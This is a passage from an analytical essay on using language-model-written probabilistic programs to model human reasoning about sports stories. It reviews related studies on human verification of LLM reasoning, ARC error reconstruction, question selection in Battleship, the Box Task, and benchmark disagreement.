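Sometimes a description made the winner depend on a team's average speed but the program didn't calculate an average, which they consider a fairly minor problem. If the program added the speeds instead, the error would rarely matter in the first two experiments. Every team there had two members, so the same team would win, though by twice the margin, which could affect answers about the margin of victory. With teams of unequal size, the error could reverse a result. For example, two rowers with a speed of 50 each would beat a single rower with a speed of 60 on total speed (100 to 60) but lose on average speed (50 to 60).

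A more serious problem was that the programs often didn't carry injuries, such as Kay's strained shoulder, into later matches until the researchers supplied functions for the order of events.

The published descriptions also differ in how they define the answer to the same question. Participants had to say who would win a new match "and by how much". Llama defined the answer as the difference between the teams' scores for a biathlon, but as the likelihood that a team would win for Kay's tug-of-war. If one team always pulls with a force of 51 and the other with 50, the likelihood is 100%, but the margin is tiny.

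Wong and colleagues found that Llama could rearrange parts of the worked examples into a model of a new sport but struggled to invent new parts. The sentence defining an athlete's strength ranking is word for word the same in the published biathlon and tug-of-war descriptions, so Llama probably copied it from the examples. Llama also assumed that stronger athletes try harder, and in the biathlon it similarly assumed that they shoot more accurately. It is doubtful that strength predicts shooting accuracy, so Llama may have carried over a pattern that suited the other sports.

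The programs also varied too little from one simulated participant to the next, probably in part because the researchers used low temperatures and kept only the best of eight background descriptions. Each program's posteriors were smoother than people's answers, which clustered around a few values.

Pooling the answers can hide both faults. Suppose that every program's answers center on 60 with a standard deviation of 20. Suppose also that each person clicks within about 5 points of a favorite value, and that these values center on 60 with a standard deviation of 19 across people. Both pools then have a standard deviation of about 20, even though each program is much less certain than each person and the programs don't differ from one another as people do.

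### Changing one number and running the program again

Anyone who reads Kay's program can list its variables, see the numbers that Llama assumed, and trace what depends on what. They can also run it to confirm that the answer follows from those assumptions. A reader who doubts that an injured athlete keeps 0.7 of their normal strength can change only that number and see whether the answer changes.

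In a simplified version, each athlete's strength comes from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and everyone tries equally hard. Kay beats Avery, hurts a shoulder, and then faces Gale, about whom we know nothing.

| Strength Kay keeps after the injury | Kay's estimated normal strength | Probability that Kay beats Gale |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no effect) | 61 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 61 | 0.58 |
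| 0.7 | 61 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 61 | 0.19 |

The top row is easy to check. If the injury has no effect, Kay loses only if Gale is the strongest of the three, which has a probability of 1/3. In the lower rows, the prediction depends heavily on the multiplier, so an answer of 0.38 deserves little confidence unless there is a good reason to choose a multiplier of 0.7. The estimate of Kay's normal strength doesn't change, because the only evidence for it is a match that Kay won before the injury had any effect.

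The name of one function in Llama's program suggests that it wrongly weakens Kay during the win over Avery. A reader can test this by changing the injury multiplier. If Kay's estimated strength also changes, the program is applying the injury too early. In the simplified version with a multiplier of 0.7, this mistake would raise Kay's estimated strength from 61 to 64 and the probability of beating Gale from 0.38 to 0.41.

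In this example, the coding error affects the prediction much less than the guessed multiplier does. The error changes the prediction by 0.03, while raising the multiplier from 0.7 to 0.9 changes it by 0.20. Even when a program contains a definite mistake, most of the uncertainty in its prediction can come from an assumption that nobody can call right or wrong.

### The cost of getting enough samples

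Sampling noise can hide an effect as small as that coding error's. With 1,000 samples per probability estimate, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 0.02, so a true difference of 0.03 could easily go undetected. With 10,000 samples, the standard error falls to about 0.007.

Producing extra samples by rejection sampling takes a lot of computation. If a run fits the story with probability p, the computer needs 1/p runs on average for each sample it keeps. In the earlier example of three match results and an injury, p was 1/160, so 10,000 samples would take about 1.6 million runs. Another independent detail with a probability of 0.05 would multiply the number of runs by 20.

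Other inference methods can avoid much of this waste. In Kay's program, an injury is a coin flip that depends on nothing else, so a programmer could set it to "true" instead of waiting for it to happen. The posterior would stay the same, and 10,000 samples would take about 80,000 runs. Importance sampling extends this idea by making some of the observed facts true in every run, then weighting each run to correct for the change.

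Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one situation that fits the story and changes it a little at a time, so it doesn't have to start over for each sample. But successive samples resemble each other, and the method can sample one explanation too often, such as that Avery is weak, and another too rarely, such as that Kay is strong. When there are few possibilities, a program can go through them all. NIPE computes the probabilities of its three trophies exactly, without sampling.

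A better inference method uses less computation or gives a more precise answer, but it doesn't correct a bad program. Rejection sampling makes bad programs easier to diagnose because it draws independent samples from the program's exact posterior. If an answer is still strange after many samples, the fault is in the program or its conditions. With an approximate method, the fault could also be in the inference.

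### What the code doesn't show

*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026), a study of visual puzzles, explains why a rule written as code is more informative than one stated in words. A language model's stated rule may be to separate spirals from other shapes, while its answers actually depend on some other feature of the pictures. If the rule is a program that produces the answer, a reader can verify that the answer came from that rule. Similarly, the 0.7 in Kay's program affects the prediction.

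The code doesn't show why Llama wrote 0.7 instead of 0.9. Llama's description gives a reason for reducing Kay's strength but not for the size of the reduction, and the reason a language model writes may not be what led to the number it wrote. The code also can't show what Llama considered and left out, if anything.

Omissions are hard to notice even when someone is looking for errors. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a test in which people and six language models that accept images checked written reasoning about images. The researchers had introduced omissions, contradictions or invented facts into the reasoning, and both groups found omissions the hardest to detect. According to the paper, this is because a reader can point to a contradiction or an invented fact but not to something missing. The problem may be worse for a probabilistic program, which leaves out nearly everything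 about the world on purpose, so a reader has to decide which of the missing things should have been there.

A program can also give a sensible-looking answer to a question that makes no sense. Wong and colleagues removed one story because a question was about an athlete who hadn't taken part in the match. Kay's program has a function that returns an effort level for any athlete in any match, even one the athlete didn't compete in, so it would answer such a question with an ordinary distribution and no warning.

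### Whether people find errors more easily in code

No experiment appears to have tested whether people find errors more reliably in a probabilistic program than in a chain of thought about the same story. The closest evidence comes from school mathematics. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 undergraduates checked worked solutions in one of four formats. Each student saw ten solutions, nine of which contained an error. The table gives the percentage of solutions that students judged correctly and the percentage of wrong steps they located.

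| Format | Judged correctly | Wrong step located |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 73.5 | 66.1 |
| Interactive text | 80.6 | 79.3 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5 | 80.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6 | 85.2 |

Locating the wrong step is a better measure than judging whether a solution is correct, because a student who called every solution wrong would have been right 90% of the time. Students located errors much better with pseudo-code than with an ordinary chain of thought, but only 0.8 points better than with text that had similar interactive features, such as colored variables and a summary of the problem. Most of the advantage of pseudo-code therefore seems to come from the interactive presentation, not the code. The paper reports the same test statistic for judging solutions, locating errors and response time, which looks like a copying mistake and is a reason for some caution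 about its significance tests.

People may also prefer a format that doesn't help them find errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a language model's reasoning, none of them a program, with 50 participants. The participants preferred formats that laid out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a simple chain of thought. With the formats they preferred, they more often mistook correct reasoning for wrong, and they often trusted answers they were unwilling to check. A tidy program with descriptive function names could have the same effect, especially on readers who don't know WebPPL.

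### Programs reconstructed from wrong answers

Researchers can also start with an answer someone has given and look for a program that would explain it. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) did this in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, using the colored-grid puzzles in ARC. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the least common shape turns red and the others turn blue. The most frequent wrong answer fits a program that colors the rightmost shape red instead. That rule works for the first two examples but not the third.

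For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small changes to a program for the correct rule. The researchers ran the altered programs and kept those that reproduced the wrong answer, allowing a difference of up to two cells in larger grids. They found at least one such program for 49% of people's wrong attempts and for 51% to 63% of those by two open language models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B (run at three levels of reasoning effort).

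The programs for people's errors were shorter than those for the correct rules. The method tends to shorten programs, so the researchers also applied it to correct answers. On the puzzles with hand-written reference programs, the programs for errors were 19% shorter, compared with 5% for correct answers. About a fifth of the errors that the method could explain fit a rule that worked for only some of a puzzle's examples. The most common type of error, at 45%, was applying the right operation using the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of how common it was.

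The language models' errors showed the same broad patterns as people's, but people and the models tended to fail on different puzzles. When GPT-OSS-120B used less reasoning effort, its errors fit simpler rules.

These reconstructed programs are much weaker evidence of how people reason than the MSA's programs are of how the MSA reasons. Llama's program produced the MSA's answer, while a reconstructed program shows only one way a person could have reached theirs. LeGris and colleagues tested their method on 148 errors they had created by altering programs. When allowed enough edits, the method found a program for all but one of these errors, but it recovered the original alteration only about two-thirds of the time. LeGris and colleagues also point out that a reconstructed program doesn't show how a person arrived at the rule.

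The same method would be harder to apply to direct judgment on the sports stories. An ARC answer specifies the color of every cell in a grid, so a program is unlikely to reproduce it by accident. A rating of 38 for Kay's chances could come from a severe injury, a low estimate of Kay's strength, or a high opinion of Gale. Researchers would need someone's answers to many related questions to tell these explanations apart.

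## What the tasks leave out of everyday reasoning

A typical story in these experiments describes a few people or objects, gives all the evidence at once, and ends with questions that the researchers chose. Participants answer on a numerical scale. Everyday reasoning is less structured. In an example from Wong and colleagues, a friend invites you to an informal boat race and mentions that Alice used to row in high school and that Elaine won yesterday with an older oar. You have to choose a teammate rather than give a number, and you may learn more facts or ask for them while you decide.

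The simpler format suits a program. When a story states few facts, rejection sampling can find enough simulated situations that fit it. The fixed questions specify what the MSA's model has to calculate, because the MSA translates them into code before it writes the model. A numerical scale matches a program's output, whereas someone who asks why a colleague was quiet at lunch wants an explanation. Language models produce explanations easily, but the measures of human fit don't assess them.

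### Nine comments and a dropped sport

The third MSA experiment is the most open of these tests because 20 participants wrote its new details, in the form of comments. Each comment had to raise or lower the chance of a particular result in a new match, and the researchers used nine of the 81 comments.

The researchers removed spam and comments that seemed to come from a language model, which hardly affects the conclusion. Their other choices made the comments easier to interpret. They kept comments only from writers who then changed their own predictions in the requested direction, which favors details with an obvious effect. A remark that two teammates had argued might have been excluded, because it could mean that they would row badly or that they would try harder to make up for it. The researchers also limited comments to one sentence, which leaves little room for one detail to modify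 another, such as a sprained wrist that a doctor has taped.

From the rest, they chose comments about one athlete and one event or trait. These are the easiest to add to a program, since "Ness took an energy drink" becomes a function that is true or false of each athlete. They excluded general remarks such as "it was raining". If rain weakened every pull by the same fraction, the same team would win, so a program would need to give rain some other effect, such as making results more random. Suppose two teams pull with average forces of 60 and 50, each varying randomly with a standard deviation of 10. The stronger team wins 76% of the time, or 64% if wet ground doubles the standard deviation. To add such an effect, Llama would have to change the rule that decides the match, and the nine comments don't test whether it can.

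Clear, short comments probably helped direct judgment too, so selecting them doesn't explain the MSA's lead, but it does limit the finding. Wong and colleagues describe the stories as introducing "arbitrary novel variables", while the experiment shows only that the MSA can handle one new fact about one person when its effect is fairly clear.

In the first experiment, 57 of the 76 participants also judged stories about synchronized diving, but they seemed confused about the sport and their answers barely correlated with each other. The researchers reasonably left diving out for this reason. But if people build their own model of each situation, their models should differ most when the sport is unclear, so the researchers lost a chance to see whether the MSA's programs would differ in the same ways. Their conclusions apply to sports that people understand in roughly the same way.

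### Evidence that arrives over time

People often form an opinion before they have heard all the evidence, and their conclusions may depend on the order in which they hear it. In exact Bayesian inference, the order makes no difference, because a hypothesis's weight is its prior multiplied by the probability it gives to each observation.

Pratiksha Thaker and colleagues showed this in 2017 with a number game. Participants saw examples from an unknown category and predicted which other numbers from 1 to 100 belonged to it. Those who saw 30, 31 and 33 first tended to settle on numbers around 30, even after they saw 24, 21, 36 and 39, which are all multiples of three. When 31 came near the end of the same seven numbers, participants settled on multiples of three and ignored the 31.

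*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this effect with a system that keeps a limited set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a short English description paired with a Python function. GPT-4 proposes and revises hypotheses as examples arrive, and the system gives more weight to those that are short and fit the examples. Because the set is limited, a hypothesis favored early can displace a better one. Participants clung to their first idea more when they had to memorize other numbers at the same time, and the researchers reproduced this by cutting the set from 70 hypotheses to 20.

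The researchers also tested the system on 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers. Limited to five proposals, it was better at predicting which rules people find difficult than an earlier program that searched up to 500,000 candidates. Its predictions matched people less well when it processed all the examples at once. GPT-4 without the Bayesian procedure did worse both at learning the rules and at matching people. The researchers deliberately left out models trained to reason at length, so these results don't show whether such models would need the procedure.

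Evidence can also be unreliable. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models an earlier experiment called the Box Task, in which 100 children aged 7 to 10 had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. A teacher in a video had told them that each key opened the box of the same color. In fact, the number on the key had to match the number of shapes on the box, and even a correct key sometimes failed. The red box fit both rules.

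A child who knows that keys can fail has a reason to try the same key again. Suppose she gives the color rule a probability of 0.80 and thinks a correct key works 70% of the time. If a key of the right color fails, and her other hypotheses predicted that it would, the probability of the color rule falls to 0.55. A second failure lowers it to 0.26. If she thought correct keys always worked, one failure would rule out the color rule.

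Of the 100 children, 66 opened every box, but only 15 worked out the number rule well enough to apply it to new boxes. Qin and colleagues' hand-written model fit the children best when it allowed for unreliable keys and could invent new pairings of keys and boxes. It ended with the number rule in about 20% of simulations, and in many of the others with a separate fact about each box. Many of the children may also have learned the boxes one by one in this way. If so, they solved the problem without the kind of coherent model that the MSA attributes to people.

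In another version, a language model wrote the rules as Python functions. It always began with the color rule, while 21 children tried something else first. GPT-5.2 could get from the color rule to the number rule, but DeepSeek V3.2 never found the number rule, even with every box fully described and reliable keys. Language models that chose keys directly, without writing rules, opened all the boxes in fewer than 15 attempts. The researchers ran this comparison only with reliable keys and complete descriptions, so it doesn't show how well direct judgment works under the uncertainty that the children faced.

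### Choosing what to ask

In the main comparisons, neither people nor systems could ask for more information. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2024) studied question-asking in *Loose LIPS Sink Ships*, using the game Battleship. The player sees part of a six-by-six grid that hides three ships and asks one question to help locate them. The researchers compared language models with people, using 605 question-and-board pairs from an earlier study of 40 people.

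Their system has a language model suggest several questions, translates each into a small program, and runs it on possible boards. It then picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

```
expected gain = uncertainty now
                − average uncertainty after the answer
```

A yes-or-no question that splits equally likely boards in half yields one bit of information. If only one board in eight would give a "yes", the question yields 0.54 bits. Asking for the length of a ship that is equally likely to cover two, three or four squares yields 1.58 bits.

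People's questions yielded 1.27 bits of information on average, compared with 0.77 for single questions from GPT-4 and 0.65 for those from CodeLlama, a small model trained on code. When the system chose the best of five questions, both models came close to the human average, and with ten they exceeded it, though people's best questions were still better. GPT-4's questions were often about things the board already showed, and giving it a picture of the board didn't help.

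The program helps select good questions, but part of the gain comes from having five attempts. Grand and colleagues didn't report what happens if GPT-4 writes five questions and picks one itself. The system also gives no credit for a question it can't translate into the special-purpose language that earlier researchers designed for this game.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues used the same principle for Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of colored shapes to discover a hidden rule. After seven tests, players judged eight new arrangements. Their system predicted people's answers better than a language model alone or a Bayesian model designed for the game. They also built a shopping assistant that asks questions to find out which product a customer wants. It chose more informative questions than ordinary prompting did. A language model estimated the probability that an answer fit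 a particular shampoo, because this was hard to express in code.

All three tasks supply the goal, but everyday reasoning often includes deciding what the question is. If a friend says on the morning of a canoe race that his wrist hurts, you might wonder whether he can win, whether he needs a doctor, or whether he wants an excuse to stay home. A program could rank these questions, but someone would have to supply variables for the possible answers and say how much each answer matters. Information gain alone isn't enough to rank them, because learning the exact size of the swelling could remove as much uncertainty as learning whether the wrist is broken. These studies test the choice of a question once the goal is known, which is easier than also having to work out the goal.

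### Exceptions, analogies, norms and hints

The mazes and gameshows have strict rules, but everyday rules have exceptions. A boathouse may close at six except for members who have a key. A program needs only one more condition if the story states the exception, but otherwise it must allow for exceptions that nobody has mentioned.

The number game is a small test of this. Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave each example a 1% chance of being mislabeled before they fitted that chance to people's answers. At 1%, each example that doesn't fit a rule divides the rule's weight by 99. Each extra word in a rule's description divides its prior by about 2.7. "Multiples of three and 31" therefore gets about 13 times the weight of "multiples of three" with 31 treated as mislabeled. Adding an exception for one example raises a rule's weight if it takes four extra words or fewer. But the exception for 31 covers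 only a number already seen, whereas the boathouse exception also covers the next member with a key.

People also reason from remembered cases. A rower may expect a crew that has just swapped seats to lose because another crew swapped seats last year and lost. A program could store past races and weight them by similarity, but most of the difficulty is in deciding which similarities matter, and someone would have to do that. The sports stories give people little chance to use such memories because they are about strangers with randomly assigned names. The MSA uses something like analogy when it adapts a tug-of-war program for a canoe race, although the researchers choose the examples.

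Social norms can change what people can infer from an action. In the small tug-of-war program worked out by hand at the start, losing a match lowers the probability that an athlete is strong from 0.50 to 0.30. If the opponent is the athlete's new boss, and everyone lets the boss win, the loss is no evidence of weakness and the probability stays at 0.50. Adding this norm to the program takes one variable, but the norm's strength varies between workplaces and the story may not mention it. Readers don't have to supply a norm like this in any of the five main comparisons with people.

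Tone and implication are harder still, because the literal meaning may be almost irrelevant. Suppose a coach is asked whether Quinn rows well and replies, "Quinn is always on time." A literal translation adds a condition about punctuality and leaves the estimate of Quinn's strength unchanged. The program needs a model of how the coach chooses what to say to capture the hint. If the coach would avoid the question 10% of the time about a good rower and 90% of the time about a bad one, the reply lowers the probability that Quinn is good from 0.50 to 0.10.

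Wong and colleagues cite a 2012 Bayesian model by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman that reproduced people's inferences about what speakers mean. The falling-blocks pipeline, by contrast, interpreted every sentence literally and missed what speakers only hinted at. To handle hints in open-ended stories, a pipeline would have to infer what else the speaker could have said and why they didn't say it.

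Some everyday concepts may be impossible to express in code. Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that even "chair" is notoriously difficult to define. One possible compromise is the design of their shopping assistant, in which a language model makes the fuzzy judgments and Bayes' rule combines them. But then a reader can no longer see in the code why an answer counts as a good fit.

### Whose judgments the averages represent

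Most of the adults in these comparisons were online volunteers, and those in the MSA study were paid to read short English stories. Their experience affects what they assume. Someone who has rowed for years may know how much a sore shoulder matters, while most participants have to guess.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, examined how well single "correct" answers represent people. They took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgment and social situations. One was BigToM, which the AutoToM study also used. They asked 117 people to rate the possible answers from 0 to 100 and say how confident they were.

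On average, people agreed with the benchmark's answer 69.7% of the time. When judging whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The benchmark labels "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69.4 for supportiveness. Ying and colleagues had chosen benchmarks with many subjective questions, so people probably disagreed with the answers more than they would on factual questions. The researchers also had only about ten ratings per item, too few to show the full range of opinion.

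Replacing the label with an average would fix only part of the problem. On some items about irony and imaginary worlds, confident people clustered at opposite ends of the scale, so the average described hardly anyone. A full distribution of answers to each question is better, but it still doesn't show how one person's answers fit together. For example, half the readers of a canoe story might think Drew is strong and will win, while the other half think Drew is weak and will lose. A system could match the distribution for both questions perfectly even if none of its simulated participants resembled a reader, because half rated Drew as strong but predicted a loss and half rated Drew as weak but predicted a win.

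Ying and colleagues recommend checking that a system's simulated individuals are as consistent as real people. This matters especially for the MSA, because its theory is about the model in each person's head. They also recommend keeping items on which people disagree, but distinguishing disagreement about the evidence from confusion about the task. By that standard, the diving stories needed a clearer explanation of the sport and another trial.

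### When people are a poor standard

Matching people's answers is the wrong aim when a task has a correct answer that people often miss. Ying and colleagues note that copying human errors may be counterproductive in fields such as mathematics.

The newer experiments show that matching people's judgments can conflict with finding the right answer. In Zendo, giving Piriyakulkij and colleagues' system more computation eventually made it match people less well. In the number game, the system resembled distracted people more closely when it used fewer hypotheses. Someone studying human memory would want these limits on computation and hypotheses, but someone using the system to identify a rule would want to remove them.

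Some uses require both predicting what people will do and knowing the correct answer. A tutor helping a child with the Box Task should predict that the child may keep trying keys of the matching color, and should also know that the number matters. If researchers scored the tutor's own choice of keys by how closely it matched the children's, a tutor that had learned the correct rule would lose points for using it.
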